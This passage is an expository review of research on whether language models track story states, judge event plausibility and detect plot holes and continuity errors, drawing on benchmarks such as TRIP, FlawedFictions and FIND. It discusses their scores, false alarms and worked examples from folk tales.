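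Researchers can also look inside a model. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) uses simple stories in which people move around and carry objects. After each sentence, a separate program called a decoder tries to work out where everyone and everything is from the language model's internal numbers. A complete sequence of locations is better evidence than one correct location, which could be luck. With the sequence, researchers can check whether an object's decoded location changes when someone moves it, stays the same during unrelated sentences, and matches the location of the person carrying it.

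However, a decoder that has learned that objects tend to stay put could fill in information missing from the language model. This is a good reason to compare several decoders, as the paper does, including simple ones that make each judgment independently. Even a perfect result would show only that the model contains the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the model's internal numbers and see whether its output changes as expected.

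### A cake inside a sigh

Researchers usually test a model's knowledge of events by comparing the probabilities it gives to sentences. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues did this with five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022). One pair was "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so a model has to take account of who did what.

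In pairs like this, where the worse sentence was usually impossible, the models gave the better one a higher probability 93 to 98 per cent of the time. That fell to 74 to 84 per cent when the worse sentence was merely unlikely, as when a boy tutors his nanny. Average human ratings were higher for the better sentence in 100 per cent of the first kind of pair and 95 per cent of the second. The perfect human score is partly due to Kauf and colleagues excluding raters who didn't separate the possible and impossible sentences clearly enough.

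Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but none matched people. This matters for stories because many implicit contradictions, such as the October blossom, are closer to the unlikely event with the boy and the nanny than to the impossible one with the laptop.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, made finer distinctions. They wrote 70 sets of phrases, with the phrases in each set differing only in their endings. They asked 149 people to sort the phrases into four categories and another 50 to rate how likely each event was, from 0 to 100. The table shows one set, with results averaged over all 70.

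| "Baking a cake inside ..." | Category | People who chose this category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| an oven | Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| an air fryer | Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| a freezer | Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| a sigh | Inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

People often disagreed with the researchers about the improbable events, and called them probable in 36 per cent of their answers. That is reasonable for baking a cake in an air fryer, which works well. People could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they rated both as about equally unlikely.

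For the models, Hu and colleagues measured *surprisal*, which is higher when a model finds the ending *c* less probable after the beginning *p*:

S(c | p) = −log P(c | p)

They tested five models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In every model, average surprisal rose in the order of the table, from probable endings to inconceivable ones. A program based on counts of word sequences in an enormous collection of text did not reliably separate the four categories, so the models had learned more than which phrases are common. The models could hardly have memorised the phrases, because the researchers wrote new ones.

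An average can hide many errors, though. Scientific research funded by "the traveller" is odd but possible, while research funded by "the microscope" is impossible even though the word suits the topic. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that when the impossible sentence had the more closely related word, every model tested did no better than chance, and some did worse. Human readers make a similar mistake when they read a report of a trial and don't notice that it says the victim was sentenced.

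Lepori and colleagues show that a model's probabilities may not reflect what it has learned. They gave models pairs of sentences, such as one about a cake in an oven and another about a cake in a freezer, and recorded the internal numbers at the final full stop, r₊ for the possible event and r₋ for the impossible one. The average of r₊ − r₋ over many pairs gives a direction, v. For a new pair, the method multiplies each sentence's numbers by the corresponding numbers in v, adds up the results, and picks the sentence with the larger total as the possible one.

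In models with at least two billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probabilities, even on misleading pairs like the one about the microscope. For example, only 5 per cent of people thought that someone could clean a cloud. In Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters, the estimate based on the sentence's probability was 57 per cent, and the one based on the internal directions was 9 per cent. Only 5 per cent of people thought that someone could stay awake for five years, and the two estimates were 60 and 25 per cent respectively.

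The distinction between improbable and impossible events appeared last during training, and young children also find it hard. So even fairly small models contain much of the relevant knowledge, but it doesn't always determine the probabilities they assign to words. Lepori and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that changing these internal directions changes what a model writes. They also used isolated sentences, but cleaning a cloud might be an ordinary chore in a story about a giant with a very long mop.

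### An unplugged telephone

Ann's story comes from TRIP, a collection of short stories about household actions. Storks and colleagues paid people to write 675 plausible stories, then had others replace one sentence at a time to produce 1,472 implausible versions. Each new sentence had to make sense by itself, so a system couldn't succeed just by spotting a ridiculous sentence.

The system sees both versions and has to do three things. It picks the plausible story, identifies the two clashing sentences in the other, and labels the physical states behind the clash. In Ann's case, unplugging the telephone leaves it without power, and ringing requires power. (The telephone must also be a landline, since a mobile phone still rings after someone unplugs its charger.)

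In a preliminary test, one system built on BERT picked the right story 78.3 per cent of the time, but it both picked the right story and identified the clashing sentences in only 2.8 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent for random guessing. It never got the story, the sentences and the physical states all right. Storks and colleagues suspect that training the system to choose a story had taught it to rely on superficial wording patterns. When they dropped that training, it chose slightly worse but gave the right reasons much more often. Another model, trained only to choose the story, reached 97 per cent, but that score doesn't measure whether its reasons were right.

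The table compares results on the final test. Each column also requires everything in the columns to its left.

| System | Right story | Right clashing sentences | Right physical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.5% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa, 2021 | 72.9% | 19.1% | 9.1% |
| InstructGPT with worked examples, 2023 | 72.6% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| Specially trained system, 2023 | 94.3% | 75.4% | 41.1% |

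The 2023 results come from Zhang, Storks and colleagues' *From Heuristic to Analytic*. Their specially trained system first chose a story and discarded the other one. It then chose the two clashing sentences and discarded the rest, so that irrelevant text would not interfere when it labelled the physical states. InstructGPT, an early relative of ChatGPT, made the same decisions in the same order but kept the whole text. When it did not follow this order, it got all three parts right in at most 10.8 per cent of cases.

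The scores for physical states probably understate what the systems understood. In another TRIP story, Mary throws a doughnut in the bin and then eats it. The official answer is that the doughnut had become inedible. A model could be marked wrong for answering that it was still edible but that nobody would want it. That is arguably the better explanation, because people do sometimes eat things out of bins.

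Later models were better at judging whether a story was plausible, but they still had difficulty explaining what was wrong with it. GITA, an Italian test modelled on TRIP, has 356 stories of five sentences each. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026) explains that the implausible stories were made by swapping two sentences or replacing one, for example so that water comes out of a microwave cold. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters classified 87.64 per cent of the stories correctly. Calling every story implausible would have scored 67 per cent, because 239 of them are. Identifying the physical states was still the hardest part for all four models compared.

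These tests combine tracking with knowledge, since a model could remember that the telephone is unplugged without knowing that this stops it ringing. Models do better on tests of tracking alone. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could keep track of changing situations, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. Previous-generation models understood the task and started well, but often failed after a certain number of steps.

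*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even models with fewer than a billion parameters can track entities, and that language models do this better than people in natural-sounding stories. Both people and models did worse in more complicated situations. The researchers used made-up words and improbable objects to check that models weren't guessing based on where things usually are. Models have an advantage in this task because they can consult every earlier word of a short story at once.

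Less is known about how models keep track of changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of the inner workings of full-sized models covered fixed facts, such as an apple being in Box 1, but not what happens when someone moves the apple.

### Does rain help a cactus?

Before 2025, some researchers gave models the story about the peanut in love to test whether the models would adjust to it. *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?* (2023) tested six models on the original Dutch stories. After the stories, "in love" was more predictable than "salted" for two of the models, as it had been for the human listeners. The other four no longer favoured either word. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, likewise found that models began to treat objects like the peanut as living things, though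 less fully than people do.

These results lend some support to the idea that word associations explain part of the human effect, because models can learn associations from text without picturing a peanut with a face. The stories date from 2006, so some may have been in the models' training data.

A model that reads fiction well has to do more than accept a strange premise. It also has to combine that premise with the ordinary facts that still hold. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this with questions about causes. In one, the model learns that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and has to say whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cactuses. The intended reasoning is:

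1. Excessive rain makes deserts expand. (stated, but false in reality)
2. When deserts expand, more cactuses grow. (unstated)
3. So excessive rain promotes the growth of cactuses.

The model has to set aside real-world knowledge about rain and deserts but still use real-world knowledge about deserts and cactuses. When the premise contradicted real-world knowledge, GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) gave the intended answer only about half the time, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. When the premise was merely new, such as that rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they scored between 60 and 75 per cent. When the premise was true, they scored at least 90 per cent.

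About half the answers to the contradictory questions therefore followed the premise. The rest agreed with real-world knowledge, but the scores don't separate recalled answers from guesses. Yamin and colleagues suggest that training models to give true answers may make them less likely to accept false premises.

The cactus question is also ambiguous, because too much water rots a cactus's roots and nothing in the premise excludes that fact. If real-world facts hold unless the work excludes them, as Friend holds, a careful reader could reasonably answer "no". So an answer marked wrong doesn't always mean that the model failed to apply the premise. The model may have used a different fact from the one the researchers had in mind.

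Logic problems avoid this ambiguity. If all felines are cats and all cats are Siamese, then all felines are Siamese. The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises without any background knowledge. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on six sets of reasoning problems, including a new one with arguments of this sort. The models averaged 72 per cent when the problems agreed with real-world knowledge and 58 per cent when they conflicted with it, even though they were told to use only the premises.

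The models were wrong 28 per cent of the time even without a conflict, so only the additional 14 percentage points suggest interference from memory. The gap didn't grow noticeably with longer chains of reasoning, but it exceeded 30 points for some arguments involving negation. When Joishy and colleagues first asked the models whether the conclusion was believable, the average gap shrank to 7 points. Addressing both questions apparently made it easier for the models to separate what is true from what follows from the premises. People have the same weakness, which psychologists call *belief bias*.

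But these problems required the models to ignore everything they knew, whereas a reader of fiction sets aside only what the story changes. Someone reading about talking frogs still needs to know that frogs can swim.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a model that returned to its earlier knowledge after being trained on the false statement that Japan's official language is Swedish. Researchers asked it for the official language of the country where the author of *Naruto*, a Japanese comic, is a citizen. Its reasoning first reached Swedish, then noted that "in reality" the language is Japanese, and it answered "Japanese". Before answering, it considered whether the question might be about a fictional scenario. Nobody had told it that the question was fictional, so its answer was sensible, and it might have answered differently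 if the question had come with a story.

Longer answers give a model more chances to drift from the premise. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked models 220 open "what if" questions and turned each answer into a diagram of causes and effects. The answers read smoothly, but they often skipped causal steps or drifted from the premise, which would create plot holes in a story. But these questions have no single correct answer, so the results also depend on how well the diagrams represent what the models wrote.

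The way a premise is presented also affects a model's internal representations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for an internal direction in Gemma 3 that separates true answers from false ones. They included prompts announcing that it was "opposite day", so that the direction would reflect what was true and not just the expected reply. They then gave the model a conversation in which an AI system talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. For questions related to the conversation, the direction reversed, so false answers looked true. Basic scientific facts were largely unaffected. A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

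This may be closer to what a good reader does than to a failure to adjust to the story. A model that worked like the readers in Badura and Berto's theory would answer questions about the story as if its premises were true, while its internal record of real-world facts stayed the same. Measuring that record alone can't show whether the model also represents what is true in the story.

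## How well do language models find contradictions in stories?

Someone who asks a model about rain and cactuses has already told it which facts to combine, but a reader of an ordinary story gets no such help. Any two sentences might contradict each other, or the story might have no contradictions at all. Many apparent contradictions arise because a character is lying or joking, or because the story has ghosts in it. To find a plot hole, a model has to know what is possible, keep track of what has happened and adjust its expectations to the story, without knowing which sentences to compare.

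Famous plot holes, such as the one about Kane's last word in *Citizen Kane*, make poor test questions because a model may have been trained on discussions of them from film sites. Researchers have therefore mostly planted new errors in existing stories.

### Negating a random sentence

In *Low-Shot Learning for Fictional Claim Verification*, Chadalapaka, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used a program to plant an error in each of 2,000 popular stories from Reddit. The program picked a sentence at random and reversed its first verb, replacing it with an opposite if it could find one and otherwise adding "not". A model then had to identify the altered sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing scored 0.03, and two small models trained for the task scored 0.18 and 0.20. The better one also had a diagram of the people and things in each story and how they were related. People scored 0.50, though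 on only ten stories.

The way the rule alters stories helps explain the low human score. Suppose a woman waves from a train and the story never mentions it again. If the program changes the sentence to say she didn't wave, the story is still consistent, and readers have no contradiction to find. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov make this objection in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, and add that as far as they know, nobody checked the altered stories by hand. The rule can also produce phrases like "she sneezed not", which reveal the edit even when there is no contradiction. Since every story had an altered sentence, the test couldn't show whether a model would correctly find no contradiction in a consistent story.

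Chadalapaka and colleagues chose not to give their models a list of real-world facts. Magic in the Harry Potter books breaks the laws of physics, so a program that applied those laws would report most of the series as a plot hole. This is a good reason not to apply every real-world fact to every story, but readers still expect some facts to hold, such as Harry's need for food.

### Negating a fact that matters

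Ahuja and colleagues wanted errors that really contradict something, and they also wanted sound stories for comparison. They built their benchmark, FlawedFictions, in six steps:

1. GPT-4o divides a story into three acts.
2. It lists the facts that the first act establishes and rates how much each one matters later. The researchers keep those of middling importance, since negating a trivial fact changes nothing and negating a central one produces nonsense.
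3. GPT-4-turbo rewrites the story as if one of these facts were false.
4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. GPT-4o sees the result with the changed lines marked, and judges whether they cause an error. The story stays in only if the answer is yes at least four times out of five.
6. At least three people judge the proposed error, and the majority decides.

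In the original opening, Launcelot is gentle and glad of other knights' fame. The rewritten version presumably made him proud from the start, so his aloofness at the end would have made sense. Restoring the original opening made that aloofness inconsistent with his character.

The blossom near Flanders probably has the same origin. If GPT-4-turbo had to rewrite the scene so that it no longer took place on a late October afternoon, it could have chosen a spring morning and added mist, crisp air and flowering branches to match. A method that negates stated facts can produce an implicit contradiction because the rewriting model also changes details that depend on the negated fact, using its own background knowledge to choose them.

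People accepted about 70 per cent of the errors they checked, which left 207 flawed stories. The researchers added 207 unaltered ones, for a total of 414. These stories average 731 words and include fairy tales, myths, legends and historical fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books. A second set has 200 fairy tales, 97 flawed and 103 unaltered, which average 2,703 words. Paid annotators checked a third of these longer stories, and the lead author checked the rest.

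The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, a model answers whether a story contains a continuity error, and its score is the share of correct answers. In the second, it also has to quote the sentences that contain the error and the sentences they contradict. It earns a point if it quotes at least one correct sentence of each kind. If the story has no error, it earns the point by answering that there is none.

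Under this scoring, a program that always answers "no error" without reading the stories gets 0.50 on both tasks, so a model that reads them can score lower than this program.

### Results for models of 2024 and early 2025

The table gives the main scores and the year each model came out. The "verifier" is a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that checks each error the first copy proposes. If the verifier rejects the error, the first copy tries again, up to five attempts.

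| System | Short stories: yes or no | Short stories: locating | Long stories: yes or no | Long stories: locating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Sentence-pair entailment model (2021) | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters (2024) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, writing out its reasoning (2024) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
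| o1, medium effort (2024) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, high effort (2025) | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking (2025) | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| People | 0.76 | 0.68 | Not tested | Not tested |

The entailment model judges whether two sentences contradict each other. It was right on 91 per cent of ordinary test pairs but failed almost completely on stories. One reason is that a story contains many pairs. A story of 40 sentences has 1,560, counting both orders, so a model that wrongly flags one pair in a hundred will raise about 15 false alarms. The other reason is that sentences in a story describe different moments. "The house was dark" and "Every window was lit" are compatible if somebody came home in between. De Marneffe,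 Rafferty and Manning required contradictory texts to be about the same event, and two sentences on their own often don't show whether they are.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people on the short stories, but no model did well on the long ones. o1 and GPT-4-turbo had the best score for locating errors in the long stories, 0.53, barely above the 0.51 a model would get by always answering "no error". GPT-4-turbo reached its score by reporting an error in only 6 per cent of the flawed stories.

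The models rank differently when only the flawed long stories are counted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking located the error in 47 per cent of them, and o1 in 12 per cent. Claude scored only 0.29 overall because it also reported errors in most of the stories that had none. An editor who wanted to catch as many errors as possible and didn't mind false alarms might still prefer Claude.

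More reasoning rarely helped. On the short stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 0.55 to 0.66 when it could think before answering, but o1 stayed about the same and o3-mini got worse. At high effort, o3-mini wrote more than 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per story, about five times the length of the story itself. On the long stories, it flagged 16 per cent of the flawed ones at low effort and 84 per cent at high effort, but most of the errors it reported weren't there. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often pursued a wrong idea about a possible plot hole instead of dropping it.

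### People overlook errors, models invent them

The table separates these kinds of failure by giving two measures for the short stories. *Precision* is the share of stories a reader calls flawed that really are flawed, and *recall* is the share of flawed stories that the reader calls flawed.

| Reader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.83 |
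| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o, writing out its reasoning | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.96 | 0.42 |

Nine undergraduates studying English read 50 of the stories, and each story received three answers. They earned five dollars a story, with a bonus for getting more than 70 per cent right. When they reported an error they were usually correct, but they missed the error in more than a third of the flawed stories. Other people had agreed that these were errors when someone pointed them out. Like the Moses illusion, this shows that recognising a contradiction is much easier than noticing one unprompted.

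Ahuja and colleagues say that people overlook details, while the best models catch more contradictions but also report more that aren't there. This is true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but o1 was more cautious than the students. Adding a verifier brought Claude's figures almost exactly into line with the students'. The difference therefore depends partly on how readily a reader reports a contradiction, and small changes to the instructions can shift this. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw two worked examples before the story, its recall rose to 0.96, but its accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.58 because it flagged so many consistent stories.

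The yes-or-no scores also include some lucky answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called 83 per cent of the flawed stories flawed but located the planted error in only 64 per cent. For o3-mini at high effort, the figures were 57 and 25 per cent, so it failed to locate the error in most of the stories it correctly called flawed.

### Halvor's bear

One of those answers concerns a Norwegian tale. A man taking a white bear to the king of Denmark asks for a night's lodging at Halvor's cottage on Christmas Eve. Trolls come there every Christmas to feast, so Halvor's household sets out food and leaves. A small troll pokes a sausage at the bear, thinking it is a cat, and the bear chases all the trolls out. A year later, a troll calls from the wood to ask whether Halvor still has his big cat. Halvor says that she is lying under the stove and now has seven kittens, "far bigger and fiercer than she is herself".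 The trolls never come back.

In the altered version, the trolls look puzzled at "not finding their usual feast", although the food is on the tables. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verifier missed this and instead flagged Halvor's claim to have the bear at home, because the bear belonged to the traveller. But Halvor is bluffing, and the trolls don't know whose bear it was. The model's answer still counts as correct in the yes-or-no task, because the story does contain an error.

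Readers have to infer that Halvor is lying. They can do so because they know that people lie to frighten off unwelcome guests, and the inference removes the apparent contradiction. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake when it flagged the Bunniah's broken promise as a contradiction.

A model that misjudges a story's genre can report a contradiction where there is none, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with a story about a talking dog named Kulloo. Before the Bunniah kills him, Kulloo asks his master to bury him carefully, head included, because he will one day save his master's life again. Later, as a judge is about to sentence the Bunniah to death, Kulloo appears in court and explains everything. Claude called this a contradiction because the story had established nothing magical that could bring a dog back from the dead. Ahuja and colleagues reply that the story had established a talking dog. That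 is weak evidence on its own, since animals talk in plenty of stories where the dead stay dead. Kulloo's prophecy is better evidence that this story allows the dead to return, but Claude mentioned it without treating it that way.

Other false alarms came from misread details. In a Native American tale, an evil spirit has killed a widow's husband and seven of her sons, and she lives with her daughter and a young son. GPT-4o flagged a contradiction when the young son grew up, incorrectly treating all her sons as dead. In another tale, the birds tell Turkey Buzzard that he may try on each suit of feathers only once. He tries on several, once each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged this as breaking his promise.

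In "Sleeping Beauty", a countryman tells the prince that about fifty years ago he heard from his father, who had heard it from the countryman's grandfather, that a princess was sleeping in the castle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verifier flagged this as contradicting her hundred years of sleep. The model apparently treated the fifty years since that conversation as the length of her sleep, but she could already have been asleep for decades when the father told the story.

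One false alarm takes a little more imagination to resolve. In an Indian tale, angels take an oil dealer to heaven by mistake. God sends him back and tells them to fetch another man "of the same name", who turns out to be a vegetable seller called Kungra. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verifier flagged this as a contradiction on the grounds that Kungra is a different name. But the tale never names the oil dealer, so a reader can assume he is called Kungra too. This bridging assumption is easy to make because God says the two men share a name.

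### When an added sentence repairs the error

A good test of bridging is to add the missing explanation and see whether the model stops reporting a contradiction. Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o add context to the flawed stories to resolve their errors, then used the repaired stories in place of the unaltered ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did much worse on this version of the benchmark.

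The drop could reflect poor repairs by GPT-4o, poor judgment by the models, or both, because nobody checked whether the repairs worked. If GPT-4o added a sentence about a warm spell to the refugee scene but left the afternoon and the morning as they were, a model that still reported an error would be right. The models may also have failed to accept explanations that did resolve the contradiction. People can accept such explanations, since they read about the vegetarian's cheeseburger at normal speed once her doctor had told her to eat meat.

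The researchers left this check out because it would have been hard work. A person can quickly judge one proposed error, but has to look for every possible error to confirm that a story has none.

An unaltered fairy tale may be in a model's training data, so the model could recognise it and answer "no error" without checking the plot. To test this, the researchers replaced the unaltered stories with the complete rewritten versions from step 3, which no model would have seen. The same two models did about as well as on the original benchmark, so recognition doesn't seem to explain much of the scores. People had not checked these rewritten stories either.

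### Training a small model to find the errors

Those scores are out of date, since the models are from 2024 and early 2025 and far behind the ones available at the end of 2026. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) later used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5, a 2024 model with only seven billion parameters, to judge whether a story had a plot hole. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its accuracy on stories from the same benchmark that it hadn't trained on rose from 57 to 89 per cent, well above the 76 per cent that people had scored on their 50 stories.

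The test set had only about 62 stories, but a gain of this size is unlikely to be luck. It is less clear what the model learned. Gurung and colleagues trained and scored it only on the yes-or-no question, so it never had to identify the error. Its average answer also shrank from 400 tokens to 115. One variant, which could replace some of its written reasoning with internal numbers, reached 85 per cent with about eight tokens per answer. Eight tokens are hardly enough to name two contradictory sentences, although the variant may have done some of the reasoning internally.

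A model could score well without understanding the plot by learning to recognise changes in style, because every flawed story contains sentences by GPT-4-turbo and the sound stories contain none. In the altered Launcelot story, for example, a narrator who writes of knights' "sword dint" suddenly calls a mission "a testament to his unmatched skills". Testing the trained model on the rewritten stories from step 3 would help show whether it relies on style, because those stories contain GPT-4-turbo's sentences but aren't supposed to contain errors.

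### Contradictions 101,000 words apart

Even the long stories in FlawedFictions are under 4,000 words, whereas real plot holes often develop over a whole novel. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (September 2026), Wan and Chen tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on stories of about 10,000 to 100,000 words. They wanted to use it to judge novels written by other models, so they first needed to know whether it could still recall the beginning of a story when it reached the end.

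Wan and Chen inserted two plainly contradictory statements into each story. The second was always in the last 10,000 words or so, and the first was just before that section, halfway back or in the opening chapter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported all 120 contradictions, including those with statements about 101,000 words apart, and put 119 in the right category, such as errors about time or a character. The distance between the statements made no measurable difference. A weaker model they had tried earlier found 93 per cent of contradictions in the shorter stories but only 53 per cent in those of 50,000 words or more.

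This is a large advance on 2025, when the best models did barely better than always giving the same answer, even on much shorter stories. But the two tests aren't equally hard. Wan and Chen describe their inserted statements as explicit and conspicuous. They also had the model look for one category of error at a time and told it which chapters to check.

Wan and Chen also inserted 24 pairs of statements that did not contradict each other into control stories. DeepSeek-V4-Pro objected to 79 per cent of these harmless pairs, mostly because the style had changed. The insertions were conspicuous even without a contradiction, so reporting all 120 contradictions is weaker evidence of the model's ability to detect them than it seems. The categories it assigned are more informative. It put 119 of the 120 contradictions in the right category, and it reported 25 per cent of the harmless pairs as the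 specific type of error the researchers were testing for. The model could clearly tell contradictions from harmless pairs, but its rate of false alarms was high.

Wan and Chen adapted their instructions from *Lost in Stories* (2026), which introduced an automatic checker for long stories. The checker, based on OpenAI's o4-mini, first picks out passages that are likely to conflict, then compares them in pairs. For each contradiction, it has to quote the evidence and explain why the passages conflict. The entailment model in FlawedFictions instead compared every pair of sentences in the story and gave no reasons.

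DeepSeek-V4-Pro had more trouble listing all the errors when nobody had planted them. In whole novels by an earlier version of Wan and Chen's writing system, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions per 20,000-word novel and 9.3 per 100,000-word novel. The longer novels had five times as much text but fewer than three times as many reported contradictions. They may have had fewer errors per page, but Wan and Chen think it more likely that the model can't list every contradiction in such a long text, so they told it to report only those that come to light in the final chapters.

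The wording of the instructions also strongly affected the results, so a low score can come from badly worded instructions as well as from a weak model. In one trial on 20 stories of about 10,000 words, researchers told the model to report only errors that appeared after a marker, but the stories contained no marker. When they added the marker before the first chapter, the model reported nearly three times as many errors. The researchers checked every report by hand and found that about the same proportion were genuine in both runs. Of all the genuine errors found in either run, the first run found about 38 per cent and the second about 91 per cent.

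### Planted and natural errors

*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both kinds of error, though in academic, legal and financial documents rather than stories. For its benchmark, FIND, experts in each field inserted an inconsistency into long technical documents by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) did best, finding 64 per cent of the inconsistencies. Lovering and colleagues also write that even the best models miss almost half. GPT-5 missed 36 per cent, so they are presumably counting its closest rivals too.

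GPT-5 also reported problems that the experts hadn't inserted. The researchers examined its 196 suggestions for 50 arXiv papers and judged 136 of them, or 69 per cent, to be real inconsistencies that the authors had missed. A benchmark that treated the original papers as free of errors would have counted all 136 as false alarms. The human review of the models' false alarms on FlawedFictions showed that it has the same problem on a smaller scale.

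GPT-5's 64 per cent is recall, while its 69 per cent is precision. The researchers could calculate recall for the planted errors because they knew where those errors were. Recall can't be calculated for the natural errors because nobody knows how many remained in the 50 papers.

The two kinds of error also arise differently. An author who forgets where Watson's wound was writes, years after the first novel, a sentence about his leg that looks normal and matches the style of the rest. A planted error is often easier to spot because the style changes or because the error appears several times, as the girls do in the Michael Hart story. A natural error in a published book has also escaped the author and usually an editor, so most of the obvious ones have already been corrected.

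FlawedFictions, by contrast, keeps only errors that GPT-4o recognises when someone points to the relevant lines and that most of the annotators agree on. This makes the answers more reliable, but excludes any error too subtle for GPT-4o and any that depends on a belief the annotators don't share.

Natural errors are also less common than those in FlawedFictions, where half the stories contain one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's precision and recall on the benchmark imply that it reported an error in about 31 per cent of the stories that had none. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 similar stories, 50 of which contain a plot hole. At the same rates, the model would correctly flag about 42 of the 50 but also flag about 290 of the others. Only one warning in eight would be right, compared with almost three in four on the benchmark.

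### How much background knowledge do the tests require?

Most of these tests reveal little about how well models find implicit contradictions. Wan and Chen's inserted statements contradict each other outright, so finding them takes a good memory but hardly any knowledge of the world. Every planted error in FlawedFictions begins with a fact stated in the first act, and the later acts often simply deny it. Anyone who understands the sentences can see the contradiction in one Vermont ghost story, where Old Man Eckert, a recluse, never speaks of his own affairs, but his neighbours later swap theories based on the personal stories he has told them.

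Some of the errors, like the blossom near Flanders, need more than that. But the benchmark gives one score for all of them, so a model could reach 0.67 mainly by finding the easier ones. Even the refugee scene doesn't show whether a model knows when trees flower, because the blooming branches are in the same sentence as the morning mist. A model that noticed only that it was supposed to be afternoon would quote that sentence and get full marks.

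Stories without contradictions may test background knowledge better than stories with them. Judging Kulloo's tale consistent requires understanding what kind of tale it is, and judging the Bunniah's consistent requires knowing that merchants sometimes cheat. But the scores don't show whether an error comes from missing background knowledge or from a misreading, such as losing count of a widow's sons.

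The story about Ann's unplugged telephone is a better test of background knowledge, because nothing in it states that the telephone can't ring. But it is only five sentences long, and the model is given a plausible version to compare it with. A test for longer stories could borrow from the experiments on Bill and the vegetarian, which changed only the earlier description and kept the critical sentences the same. One version might have refugees walking under blossom in Flanders in October, and the other might put them in Pretoria, where jacarandas flower that month. Only the place would differ, and neither version would include mist, morning or other details that hint at the answer. A model that uses knowledge of when trees flower should flag only the Flanders version as a contradiction. If it flags both, it has probably learned only that blossom and October seldom appear together.

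## Do stories written by language models respect what they leave unstated?

Writers leave out most of what happens in their stories and rely on readers to supply it. A language model writing a story can therefore create a contradiction by leaving out an event that readers need, or by relying on background knowledge that doesn't suit the setting. Researchers have mostly used a second model to check stories for such errors, so their results depend on how well that model understands the stories.

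### Summaries and modern retellings

Ahuja and colleagues had language models from 2024 shorten 200 fairy tales to about 1,000 words each and reset 207 short stories in the present day. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verifier to check the originals and the new versions for continuity errors.

It flagged 31 per cent of the original fairy tales and at least 45 per cent of the summaries, with GPT-4o doing best. In the retelling task, it flagged 14 per cent of the originals and between 27 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 53 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) of the retellings.

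These are not the shares of stories that really contain errors, because most of the reports on the originals were probably false alarms. On the short stories in the plot-hole benchmark, this detector caught 63 per cent of the flawed stories and wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of the others. If it did equally well on the retellings, and *x* is the share with a real error, then

share flagged = 0.63*x* + 0.15(1 − *x*)

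By this estimate, about a quarter of Claude 3.5 Haiku's retellings and four fifths of GPT-4o-mini's contain real errors. But the estimate assumes that the detector is as accurate on a model's modern prose as it is on old tales, and the printed examples give some reason to doubt that.

### A sleeping dragon

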